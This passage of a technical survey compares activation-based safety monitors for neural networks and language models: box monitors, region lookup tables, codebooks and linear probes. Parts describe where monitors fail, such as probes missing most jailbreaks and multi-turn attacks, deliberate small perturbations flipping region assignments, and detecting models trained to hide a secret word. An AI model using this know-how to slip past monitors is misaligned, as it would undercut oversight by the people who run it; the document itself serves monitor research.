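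Raising γ made each warning more reliable, but it also made the monitor miss most of the errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of images, or 119 in every 10,000. With γ = 0, the monitor would flag 766 of those 10,000 images and catch 82 of the errors, or about 69%. With γ = 1 it would catch 37%. With γ = 2 it would flag only 60 images and catch 19 errors, or 16%. Using γ = 0 instead of γ = 2 would therefore produce 706 more warnings and catch 63 more errors, which is about 11 extra checks for each extra error caught. That would be worthwhile for a team reviewing medical scans, but probably not for a car that brakes at every warning.

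The stop-sign monitor seems to have remained more useful. Between γ = 0 and γ = 3, its warnings fell by 86%, while the number of errors it flagged fell by only a quarter. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, in which the flagged errors would have fallen from 8 to 6, too few to support a general conclusion.

The stop-sign monitor also lowered resolution in another way, by tracking only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, those that most affected the network's score for "stop sign". Ignoring a neuron merges every pair of patterns that differ only in that neuron, so ignoring 63 neurons can merge up to 2^63 patterns into one. Cheng and colleagues limited the number of neurons partly because they stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure that handles about 200 neurons at most.

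Raising the resolution is harder to combine with γ. In the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe an extension that uses two bits to sort each neuron's value into four intervals. They note that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the intervals are coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, but moving from the first to the third changes only one.

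An unmatched pattern is useful to these monitors because it reveals an unfamiliar input. But a lookup table has no row for that pattern, and so no label or edit to apply. A resolution that works well for detecting unfamiliar inputs can therefore be much too high for deciding what to do about them.

### Boxes with adjustable resolution

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron over a set of examples, and accepts a new activation if each neuron's value is within that neuron's range. A single box around two separate clumps includes the empty space between them, so builders usually cluster the examples first and draw a box around each cluster. The number of clusters sets the resolution.

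In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), Wu, Falcone and Bensalem looked for a way to choose that number. They lay a grid over the single large box and work out what share of its cells the smaller boxes touch. In their example with five data points, the grid has 25 cells and two boxes touch 4 and 3 of them, which gives 28%. They call this figure "clustering coverage", but it measures space rather than activations, and a lower figure means tighter boxes. The program adds clusters one at a time and stops when another would reduce the total squared distance to the cluster centres by less than a set fraction, τ, so a smaller τ gives more clusters.

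Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of 12 values of τ, four layers and ten digits. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which the monitors should reject. Shrinking the boxes by lowering τ could always catch more of the clothing, and in most cases the number of correctly accepted digits changed only when τ fell below 0.1, so most of the boxes had been larger than necessary. The best setting also varied by digit, and τ barely affected the monitors for 3, 5, 6 and 9, so they recommend tuning each class separately.

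They also warn about clusters with a single example, each of which produces a box with no width. Such boxes make the monitor look very precise on the recorded data, because the boxes for right and wrong answers no longer overlap, but almost no new activation can fall inside them.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, where they varied the number of clusters on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. More clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 per class, more clusters slightly worsened the detection of unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. They attribute this to noise, because the highest and lowest values in a small cluster depend heavily on which few examples are in it.

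By default, they set the number of clusters in a class to the square root of its number of training images. For 5,000 images this gives 70 clusters with about 71 images each, and for 500 it gives 22 clusters with about 23 each. Both the number of clusters and the number of images per cluster therefore increase as the data grow. In the rough formula above, the best K grows as the square root of N only when d = 2 and faster in higher dimensions, so the rule is cautious about adding clusters.

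Their monitor also replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. For each box, it counts the values that fall outside their ranges, and the lowest count is the score. An activation that misses a box by one value out of hundreds gets a score of 1, whereas the original box monitor would have rejected it. This makes small boxes less risky, though a score of 1 still doesn't determine which edit to apply.

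Engineers still use the simple version. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) puts a box monitor on the internal features of a network that finds runways in images to help aircraft land.

### From 125 regions to hundreds of billions in language models

The widest comparison on language models is *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which tested 180 ways of dividing up the activations of Alpaca and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters each) and CodeLlama (13 billion). Every method starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Some methods then divide 3, 5 or 10 of these directions into 5, 10 or 15 intervals each, forming grids that range from 125 cells to about 577 billion. The others keep 512 to 2,048 directions and sort the activations into 200, 400 or 600 clusters, using either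 k-means or a Gaussian mixture, which fits overlapping bell-shaped clouds that can stretch in different directions.

As a model writes, its activations move from region to region, and Song and colleagues record how often each move occurs. To detect false answers, they score each region by the average truthfulness of the recorded answers that passed through it, then average the scores of the regions a new answer passes through. To detect adversarial text (text altered to fool a model) or text in an unusual style, they check how common the moves it produces are in normal text.

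The best number of regions varied enormously:

| Task | Model | Best division | Regions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text | Alpaca | grid on 10 directions | hundreds of billions | 0.83 |
| Adversarial text | Llama 2 | grid on 5 directions | 759,375 | 0.80 |
| Unusual style | Llama 2 | Gaussian mixture | 200 | 0.85 |
| False answers to general questions | Alpaca | grid on 3 directions | 125 | 0.71 |
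| Code that fails its tests | CodeLlama | k-means | 600 | 0.90 |
| Poor summaries of code | CodeLlama | k-means | 200 | 0.74 |

On both models, the five best settings for adversarial text were all grids. This is plausible for the same reason that the digit monitor worked. With so many cells, unusual text often makes moves that normal text never made, and the lack of a record for those moves makes it detectable. Assigning truthfulness scores requires recorded examples in each region, and a few hundred regions were usually enough for that task. Resolution barely mattered for Alpaca's answers to general questions, where 125 cells, 1,000 cells and 600 Gaussian clusters all reached 0.71.

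These results are optimistic because they are the best of 180 attempts. A typical setting did much worse. Average AUROC across the ten combinations of model and task ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, even after Song and colleagues excluded settings that showed no significant difference between normal and abnormal text.

Song and colleagues also checked whether coverage, measured as the share of regions that appear only in the test data, predicts how well a table works. Clusters generally did better than grids on this measure, because grids create cells whether or not any activations fall in them. But its correlation with AUROC ranged from −0.33 to 0.42 across the ten combinations, so it was nearly useless as a predictor. This is perhaps partly because it counts regions instead of activations, so an unseen region that comes up once counts as much as one that receives a tenth of the activations. The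 best predictor was how closely a region's average score matched the examples inside it, with correlations of 0.81 or higher.

Judging a table by the purity of its regions is risky if the builder uses the same data to draw the regions and to check them. Suppose half the answers are false and the regions are unrelated to truth. A region with two examples will still be all true or all false half the time, one with five about 6% of the time, and one with ten about 0.2% of the time. A builder who keeps adding regions until they look pure will therefore end up with too many. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) chose its number of k-means clusters by how close each cluster's rate of false answers was to 0% or 100%. Even so, the clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two seemed to have slightly higher rates of false answers.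 The paper had reduced the activations to 100 directions without regard to whether the answers were true, so most of those directions may have been unrelated to truth.

To find directions related to safety, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, collect middle-layer activations for 320 prompts (256 safe and 64 harmful) and for the same number of conversations. PCA on this contrasting set gives 8 directions, and k-means then sorts the results into 32 regions, with an average of 20 recorded inputs each. The coarsest possible grid on 8 directions, with two intervals per direction, would have 256 cells and an average of only 2.5 inputs per cell.

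A region's score is the share of its recorded inputs that were safe. For a new prompt, the program finds the regions that the last three tokens fall in. It adds those regions' scores to a score for how common the moves between them are in safe text. For example, a request to write a script exploiting software vulnerabilities moved from a region where 92% of inputs were safe to one where 12% were, a move with a probability of 0.01 in safe text. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations across six models of about 7 billion parameters. The region scores alone reached 0.920 on prompts.

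The safe and harmful examples came from two different datasets, so differences in style could explain part of this success, but tests on other datasets suggest that they don't explain most of it. At one threshold the monitor caught 87% of harmful inputs and accepted 97% of ordinary ones, although for one model, Koala, it caught only 53% of harmful inputs. The results show that 32 regions can be enough once a builder has found good directions. They don't show that dividing the activations into regions improves detection, since a linear probe on the same 8 numbers might do as well.

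### What to do with a sparse region

High resolution leaves some regions with too few examples. The simplest remedy is to merge them with their neighbours. Hash keys make this easy, since dropping the last 4 bits of a 16-bit key merges 65,536 regions into 4,096. Merging only the sparse regions preserves detail where examples are plentiful. The builder also needs to compare labels before merging. If a region with 8 examples about making a poison joins one with 50 about cookery, the merged region has plenty of examples but no edit, and the table no longer separates poison-making from cookery.

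A hierarchical table avoids the need to choose a single resolution. It stores large regions, the smaller regions inside them, and a label and an example count for each. The clustering method that Yahiaoui and colleagues prefer already produces such a hierarchy, because it starts with individual examples and repeatedly merges the closest groups. At run time, the program finds the smallest region containing the activation. If that region has too few examples, the program uses the larger region around it.

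Suppose the small region has 4 examples, 3 of them harmful, and the larger one has 200, of which 20 are harmful. A strict fallback would ignore the small region and report a 10% chance of harm. The program could instead blend the two regions' rates by counting the larger region's rate as, say, 20 extra examples. The estimate would then be (3 + 20 × 0.10)/(4 + 20), or about 21%. If the small region had 400 examples, 300 of them harmful, the same formula would give 72%, close to the region's own 75%. Blending keeps the estimate from changing suddenly when a region gains its tenth or twentieth example, and the builder can blend edits in the same way.

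Falling back to larger regions can bring nominal coverage to 100%, since the largest region contains everything. But the answer then describes the common text around the activation, which may have lacked a close match because it came from something quite different. A builder should therefore report how often the program falls back, and how far, alongside the coverage figure.

The remaining option is to abstain. The program in Wu and colleagues' design draws boxes around both correct and incorrect decisions, and returns "uncertain" when an activation falls in both kinds. An activation table could do the same when a region has too few examples or its examples conflict, and send the text to a slower check. If the table missed as often as the digit monitor did at γ = 0, it would send 7.66% of inputs for checking, close to the 8% of prompts that Google DeepMind's probes pass to a full language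 model. That rate may be practical when the slower check is automatic, but 76,600 of every million inputs would be far too many for human reviewers.

The miss rate also needs watching after release, because people may start using the model for things the recorded text didn't include. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating frequent unseen patterns as a sign that the inputs have changed and the network may need updating. The builder of a lookup table can also use the misses to decide which text to collect next.

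## Reading a label: regions compared with continuous probes

A linear probe with a threshold is a table with two regions. The edge between them is the hyperplane where the score w · x + b equals the threshold. The builder uses labelled examples to place this edge, whereas the tables in the previous sections mostly get their edges without labels. The probe also keeps its score, so dividing the gap between the score and the threshold by the length of w gives the distance from the activation to the edge.

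Conversely, a nearest-code table can be written as a set of linear scores. The squared distance from an activation x to a code c is ‖x‖² − 2c · x + ‖c‖². The first term is the same for every code, so the nearest code is the one with the highest value of c · x − ‖c‖²/2, which is a linear score with weights c and constant −‖c‖²/2. A table with 800 codes therefore computes 800 linear scores and keeps only the index of the highest.

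In the four-code example, the prompt at (4.5, 2.8) scores 12.3 for B (household chemicals) and 11.5 for D (making a poison). The reworded prompt at (4.5, 3.1) scores 12.6 for B and 13.0 for D. Subtracting B's formula from D's leaves four times the second entry, minus 12, so the edge between the two regions is a linear probe on the second entry with a threshold of 3. A table with only two codes, the average harmless activation and the average harmful one, is equivalent to a difference-of-means probe with its threshold halfway between the averages.

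Both methods have flat boundaries, so if a table does worse than a probe, it may be because its boundaries are in the wrong places or because it discards the scores.

### What the region number leaves out

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless texts average 0 and its scores for harmful texts average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The full score has an AUROC of 0.92. Keeping only whether the score is above 1 lowers this to 0.84. Dividing the scores into four ranges, with cuts at 0, 1 and 2, gives 0.90.

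A few regions can therefore preserve most of a score if they are slices along the right direction. The two-region version catches 84% of harmful texts and flags 16% of harmless ones, and a company that can't accept that many false alarms has to move the boundary between the regions. With four slices, the company can instead flag just the top one, which catches 50% of harmful texts and flags 2.3% of harmless ones.

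A probe's continuous score is useful when someone wants to rank texts for review, change the threshold later or treat borderline cases differently. A monitor that makes one yes-or-no decision at a fixed threshold doesn't need to keep it. Google DeepMind's monitor uses the score to send borderline prompts to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that the best range of scores to send on isn't centred on the probe's threshold, because false alarms and misses aren't equally bad, so they set the range's upper and lower limits separately. The probe and language model together cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt.

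A table can do something similar by deferring on regions whose examples conflict, but it still treats activations at a region's centre and edge the same way. Rumbelow suggests distinguishing them by storing the difference between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest reference points, and testing whether classification errors are more common when this difference is small.

### How Exemplar Partitioning draws its regions

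Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning builds regions without labels and then tests them on the same tasks as probes, which allows a fairly direct comparison between the two. It finds its reference points, or exemplars, by leader clustering.

The program first takes a sample of activations and computes their centre. It subtracts this centre from every activation, because activations in a language model share a large offset from the origin that would otherwise make them all look similar. It scales each result to length 1, so only direction remains. The distance between two activations is then 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

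The builder sets the resolution by choosing a percentile p. With p = 1, about 1% of the pairs in the sample are closer together than the distance threshold. A smaller p gives a smaller threshold and more regions. Using a percentile adapts the threshold to each layer and model, but the same p can still produce very different numbers of regions.

The program then reads a stream of activations. Each one joins the region of its nearest exemplar if that exemplar is within the threshold, and otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region. Building stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, adds no new region. The program also keeps a running average of each region's members, but doesn't use it to assign activations. When Rumbelow tried using it, a few regions often drifted toward the overall average and took in most of the stream.

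The number of regions depends on both the data and p. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, p = 8 produced 89 regions for chat, 54 for mathematics and 42 for code. Building one dictionary of 5,796 regions took 3.6 million activations, about a thousandth of the number used to train a comparable sparse autoencoder. Once the dictionary is built, the threshold no longer applies, and every new activation goes to its nearest exemplar, however far away it is.

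### Region frequencies as inputs to a classifier

To measure how much information the regions keep, Rumbelow assigned every token of a text to a region and calculated the share of tokens in each. A linear classifier then used these shares to predict labels such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the language of the text. For comparison, a second linear classifier used the average of the raw activations over the same tokens. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the classifier using 203 regions had an accuracy of 0.786, and the one using raw activations had an accuracy of 0.959.

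| Input to the classifier | Accuracy relative to the full probe | Errors per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 203 regions | 82% | 214 |
| Shares of 1,193 regions | 85% | about 185 |
| Shares of 5,129 regions | 89% | about 145 |
| Shares of 20,295 regions | 90.5% | about 130 |
| Average raw activation | 100% | 41 |

The relative accuracies overstate how well the regions perform, because guessing also achieves a good share of the full probe's accuracy. Even with the finest dictionary, the classifier makes about three times as many errors as the full probe. Using a hundred times as many regions only halves the gap, which fits the slow decline in error described in the previous section. The finest dictionary also gives its classifier nearly nine times as many inputs as the raw activation's 2,304.

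Still, the 203 regions keep a surprising amount of information. The program reduces each token's 2,304 numbers to a region number that takes less than one byte to store, and it still predicts the label correctly for nearly four texts in five. Averaging helps because it replaces each token's all-or-nothing region assignment with the share of the text's tokens in each region, which is a graded number. A lookup that has to act on one token can't use averaging in this way.

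The test also needs a trained classifier on top of the regions, so it measures what information the region numbers preserve and doesn't show that a person could read the answer off a single row. With only one region as input, the classifier's accuracy was 0.641, compared with 0.652 for a single raw entry. A single raw entry is a weak baseline, since concepts rarely correspond to individual entries. With five inputs each, accuracy was 0.708 for regions and 0.780 for raw entries.

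### Concept detection on AxBench

The regions did much better on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept has 144 generated training texts, half of which contain the concept. Some test texts are deliberately difficult and use a related word in another sense. For a concept about mathematical roots, such a text might discuss the roots of a tree. A detector scores every token, and the highest score becomes the score for the text.

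For each concept, Rumbelow computed the cosine similarity between every token and each region's average direction. She chose the region whose similarities best separated the training texts and used it on the test texts. The table gives the results for layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and the published scores for other methods.

| Detector | Use of the labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
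| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | train the direction | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | train the direction | 0.946 |
| Difference of means | compute the direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | choose a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts | train weights on words | 0.931 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 18,674 regions | choose a region | 0.930 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 686 regions | choose a region | 0.919 |
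| Exemplar Partitioning, 2,037 regions | choose a region | 0.915 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | choose a feature | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 226 regions | choose a region | 0.889 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | none | 0.755 |

The best dictionary comes within 0.009 of a trained probe, but the detector doesn't check which region a token belongs to. It measures how far each token points along a region's average direction, which is what a linear probe does, apart from the centring and scaling. A text can therefore score highly even if none of its tokens falls in the chosen region. The result is good evidence that averaging nearby activations produces useful probe directions, but very little evidence for hard lookup.

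The exemplars did worse than the averages as directions, even though the exemplars determine the edges between regions. With 5,796 regions, the exemplars scored 0.832 and the averages scored 0.937. Increasing the number of regions to 18,674 lowered the averages' score slightly, possibly because each average is based on fewer activations, or because, with so many candidates, a few will separate the 144 training texts by luck.

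The benchmark is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.931. One language model wrote the training examples that contain the concept and another wrote those that don't, so a detector could also pick up on differences in style.

With the same sparse autoencoder, choosing a feature by its automatically written description gave 0.755, while choosing one with labelled texts gave 0.911, which shows how much depends on the label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a similar effect in steering when they named an autoencoder's features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They regard an autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. The labels of a region table are also unknown, so its builder would probably gain more from checking them against labelled texts than from adding regions.

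### Rebuilding the regions in a different order

The regions that leader clustering produces depend on the order of the data. Suppose three activations point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and the threshold allows a difference of up to 25 degrees. If the one at 0 degrees arrives first, the one at 20 joins it and the one at 40 starts a second region. If the one at 20 arrives first, the other two join it and there is only one region.

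Rumbelow measured this by building dictionaries from the same text in five different orders, at each of three resolutions. She paired regions from different dictionaries so that their average directions matched as closely as possible. To predict which regions would reappear, she multiplied the number of members in a region by the square of its coherence, which is 1 if all the members point the same way and falls as they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.3 scores about the same as one with 100 members and a coherence of 0.95.

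The matched directions had an average cosine of about 0.81 (36 degrees) for the best-determined fifth of regions and about 0.60 (53 degrees) for the worst fifth. Unrelated directions in a space this large are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the builds do produce related regions. But even the best-determined regions differ between builds, so a label or edit written for one build can't simply be copied to the next.

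A builder can avoid the problem by saving one set of exemplars and never rebuilding it, though the edges would still depend partly on which texts came first. Rumbelow also suggests ranking the regions by the stability measure and setting aside the least stable. In a lookup table this would reduce coverage, because activations in those regions would no longer have a trusted entry.

A difference of means doesn't depend on the order of its examples, and ordinary logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, reaches the same best answer from any starting point. More elaborate probes can give different results depending on where training starts. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on a validation set. This lowered the error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical run.

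### Why finer regions don't isolate features

An activation usually reflects several things at once. For a colour word, it might reflect mainly the colour, then the language of the sentence, then the word's grammatical role. Coarse regions group activations by the strongest of these, so there might be one region for red and another for blue. Finer regions would split each colour by language, and still finer ones would also split by grammatical role.

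With 10 colours, 5 languages and 4 roles, there are up to 200 regions, and no single region covers all the French examples. Identifying French with a table would require combining up to 40 regions, each with its own small sample of examples. A linear probe can learn one direction for French from all the French examples, whatever their colour or role.

Rumbelow tested this with 300 prompts that contain a number, a colour in brackets and a final colour, such as "40 (blue) red". At a coarse setting, the program found three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer setting it found six, one for each ordered pair, but no region for "blue in brackets". In a second set of prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. It split the red and blue regions in two but had no region of its own.

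The distances held some of the missing information. With three regions, the nearest always matched the final colour and the second-nearest always matched the colour in brackets, so a program that kept the two nearest regions could have recovered both colours from the coarse dictionary. This is a simple, artificial case, and a feature that always has a small weight might not affect the order of the distances.

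For safety monitoring, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each token by its similarity to 600 stored prompts, averages these descriptions over the response and trains a probe on the result. The stored prompts serve as codes, but the probe receives all 600 graded similarities instead of one region number. Describing activations relative to shared prompts also makes it easier to reuse a monitor on a different language model, whose raw activations have different coordinates.

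### When one edge is not enough

Regions have an advantage when the activations for a label form several separate groups. In the four-code example, suppose A and D need a warning and B and C don't. A and D are at opposite corners of the square, so no straight line separates them from B and C. A table can separate them because each region has its own label.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAxBench* that a single direction often works for a two-way concept such as refusal, but that many concepts have more than two values. The activations for days of the week, for example, tend to form a circle. A single straight cut can separate the weekend from the working week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. Seven codes, one for each day, could represent any grouping.

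Their own experiments test steering on six concepts and four models, using ten methods. Flat surfaces with several dimensions steered more reliably than single directions, mostly because the surfaces started from the concept's average activation instead of the origin. This suggests that an activation's position can matter as well as its direction. A code records both unless the builder has scaled the activations to length 1.

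However, probes can also draw more than one boundary. Several linear probes can each cover one group, and a small neural network can learn a curved boundary. Both use labels to place the boundaries and still give a score.

### Finding categories that nobody labelled

A probe detects only what its builder thought to collect examples of. Someone who trains a probe for harmful requests may leave out a kind of harm that the model represents, and a test set with the same gap won't reveal the mistake. Regions built without labels could reveal that kind of harm, because activations that are close together form a region whether or not anyone has a name for them. Rumbelow found, for example, that such regions separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones in two chat models.

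She also looked for secret words in 21 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B. Earlier researchers had trained each version to give clues about a secret word without ever using it. For each version, she recorded activations at two fixed formatting tokens that come before the model's reply, built a dictionary, and ran the original model on the same conversations. She then listed the regions that contained activations from the retrained model but none from the original. To read a region, she found the vocabulary words whose vectors were closest to the region's average direction.

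In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one listed region had the secret word among its four closest words. For "book" and "song", the closest words were related words, such as "novels" and "musicians". The method failed for "rock" and "salt". The program made the list without knowing the secret word. A simple rule that checked only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the retrained model succeeded in 13 versions, so a person would often have to read further down the list to find the right region.

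Nobody can build a probe for a secret word without knowing the word. But subtracting the original model's average activation from the retrained model's might also point to the word, so the experiment doesn't prove that regions are necessary.

A similar doubt came up with sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an autoencoder feature that could distinguish human from AI writing in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The feature exposed a flaw in the dataset, where the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over a large collection of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw.

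### Autoencoder features against plain probes

Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiment used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging grammar. They trained classifiers on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, and compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. They then asked whether someone who already had the ordinary methods would gain anything from the autoencoder.

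With plenty of data, adding the autoencoder slightly lowered the average result. It gave no meaningful improvement with few examples or very uneven classes, and it did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. It also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. A region with a clear English label could fail in the same way.

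When both methods used only the last token, the autoencoder beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of the tasks. It won on 19.6% when it could use every token but the probes were still limited to the last one, and on 8.7% when both could use every token. Lamsiyah and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the baseline matters, but they warn against using it to explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their features and classifiers.

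One of these disagreements bears directly on hard assignment. Another group had reported that autoencoder features worked better when converted to bits, with 1 for values above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this in their own setup and got worse results than with the graded values. Many bits still carry far more information than a single region number, so a lookup table that keeps only the region would probably lose more.

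### The standard a table has to meet in 2026

By 2026, probes had moved from analysis to deployment as safety tools, including as monitors for misuse (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). *Undercurrent* lets an engineer choose between probes that can stop a response while the model is writing it and probes that only observe.

The simplest linear probe is no longer the best comparison for a new table. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on cyberattack requests, a probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt had a weighted error of 6.18%. The probe they selected, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, had an error of 2.64%, close to the 2.04% of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simple probe did worst on long prompts, where a short harmful passage barely changes the average, and it missed 99% of the attacks there compared with 3% for the selected probe. It also missed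 70% of known jailbreaks and 63% of attacks spread over several turns.

Region frequencies have the same weakness as the simple probe. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 300 harmful tokens change any region's share by at most 0.03 percentage points. A table could also count regions within short windows, but then each count would rest on a few all-or-nothing assignments.

Probes also tolerate the numerical differences that arise when the same model runs with a different batch size or precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* tested 768 probes of three designs and found these differences harmless when the probes read the activations of a fixed prompt. The differences were small and had no consistent direction, so they rarely added up to a large change in a probe's score.

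## Region boundaries: why small changes can alter the answer

Small numerical differences between runs can affect a lookup table with hard assignment more than a probe, because the table returns either the same row as before or a different one. The result depends on the activation's margin, which is its distance to the nearest edge of its region. A change smaller than the margin can't cause a boundary flip, whatever its direction, but a larger change may cause one if it points toward an edge.

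### Measuring the margin

In a codebook, the edge between the regions of codes a and b consists of points equally far from both. For an activation x in a's region, the distance to that edge is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

The numerator is zero at the boundary. Moving x a distance t straight toward the boundary lowers the numerator by 2t‖a − b‖, so dividing the numerator by 2‖a − b‖ gives the distance from x to the boundary.

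In the four-code example, the prompt about cleaning products at (4.5, 2.8) is in B's region (household chemicals). Its squared distance is 3.49 from B and 5.09 from D (making a poison), and the two codes are 4 apart. Its distance to their shared edge is the difference between the squared distances divided by twice the distance between the codes, which is 1.6/8, or 0.2. The same formula gives 1.5 for A and 1.2 for C. The margin is the smallest of these, 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 that the rewording moved the activation.

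Rumbelow suggests storing the difference between the two smallest distances, which is a rougher measure. Half that difference is never more than the margin, so it is a safe estimate, but it can be much too low. If x is 10 from its own code and 10.1 from another, and the two codes are 2 apart, half the difference is 0.05 while the edge is 0.5 away. High-dimensional activations are often far from every code, so the full formula is worth the small extra computation.

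The other assignment rules have simpler margins. In a grid, the margin is the distance to the nearest cut. With random hyperplanes, the margin is the smallest distance from x to any hyperplane in the key, where the distance to a hyperplane with normal vector r is |r · x|/‖r‖.

### Why more dimensions bring the edges closer

Suppose a region is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length w. A point is at least δ from every face only if each of its coordinates is at least δ from both ends of its range. For a point chosen uniformly at random, each coordinate meets this condition with probability 1 − 2δ/w. The share of the cube's volume within δ of a face is therefore 1 − (1 − 2δ/w)^d.

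| Dimensions | Within 0.1% of the width | Within 1% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% | 19% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 33% | 88% |
| 100 | 18% | 87% | 99.997% |
| 4,096 | 99.97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In 4,096 dimensions, about 99.97% of points are within 0.001w of some face of their cube, where w is the cube's width. A step of that length in a random direction still changes the cell only about 5% of the time, because it is spread over all 4,096 coordinates and typically moves each by about 0.000016w. Random noise is therefore much less of a problem than a deliberate change, since someone who can choose the direction can move almost any point into another cell with a step of the same length.

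Changes to real text aren't random steps, either. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the input to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models in six ways, including typos, changed words and shuffled tokens. Different alterations had distinguishable effects on the models, and measures of the output didn't fully capture the changes in the activations. So if a model still gives the same answer after a typo, that doesn't show that the table still returns the same row.

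### Where real activations lie

Activations don't spread evenly through 4,096 dimensions, although the volume argument assumes they do. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates how many dimensions activations occupy in six small language models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and activations with 768 to 2,048 entries. One method gave a peak of 19 to 22 dimensions across the layers, and another gave 23 to 30. With 20 dimensions instead of 4,096, the share of a region's volume within a thousandth of its width from the boundary falls from 99.97% to 3.9%.

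A table benefits from the data's low dimension only if its regions follow the data. A grid on the raw entries cuts a 20-dimensional surface into tiny pieces, because it uses thousands of sets of parallel planes. A codebook with 800 codes avoids this. It has only about 1.4 regions along each of the 20 directions, so a typical region is nearly as wide as the whole cloud of activations.

Clumping can help further if the activations form separate clumps with one code each, because the edges then fall in the empty gaps between clumps. If there are more codes than clumps, some edges have to cut through a clump, where there are many activations.

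Mabrok also measured how close activations are to region boundaries that exist in every language model. To choose the next token, a model computes a linear score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary and picks the token with the highest score. This divides the final layer's activations into regions, as a codebook does. The gap between the two highest scores was below 0.5 at 40% to 51% of positions. At a gap of 0.5, the top token is only about 1.6 times as likely as the second.

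The number of activations within a given distance of a region boundary grew roughly in proportion to that distance, so there was no empty zone around the boundaries. The larger models had somewhat wider gaps on average, but in all six models about 5% of positions had a gap below roughly 0.05, which is almost a tie. Mabrok attributes these near-ties to language itself, since several words are often equally good continuations.

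These numbers may not apply to a table of topics or harms in a middle layer. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, many of them near-synonyms, whereas cookery and poison-making are quite different. But the numbers show that learned regions can have many activations near their edges. To check a particular table, a builder can compute the margins of new activations and compare them with the changes that typos and rewordings cause.

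### Better-shaped regions can't remove the edges

Any table with at least two regions has a boundary, because a straight line from one region to another must leave the first region at some point. The builder can still choose how many regions meet at a point and how much boundary the table has in total.

In a square grid on a plane, four cells meet at every corner. Shifting alternate rows, as in a brick wall, reduces this to three. The Lebesgue covering theorem, a result in topology, states that if finitely many closed sets cover a d-dimensional cube and none of them touches two opposite faces, then at least d + 1 of the sets share a point. In the plane, d is 2, so three is the minimum under these conditions.

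Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Rounding*, extended the brick-wall idea to any number of dimensions. An ordinary grid has corners where 2^d cells meet, which is more than a million in 20 dimensions. They constructed an arrangement of cubes in which no point has more than d + 1 cells nearby, or 21 in 20 dimensions. "Nearby" means within 1/(2d) of a cube's width in every coordinate, or 2.5% for d = 20. They also proved that d + 1 is the minimum if the cells are limited in size, because for any distance, however small, some point has at least d + 1 cells within that distance. An arrangement that achieves this minimum can't keep it beyond a distance of D/(2√d), where D is the largest width of a cell.

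For larger distances, the later paper *Geometry of Rounding* (2023) shows that some point always has at least (1 + 2ε/D)^d cells within a distance ε, where d is the number of dimensions and D is the cell width. With 20 dimensions and a distance of a tenth of a cell's width, that is at least 39 cells, so small changes in different directions from that point could produce 39 different rows.

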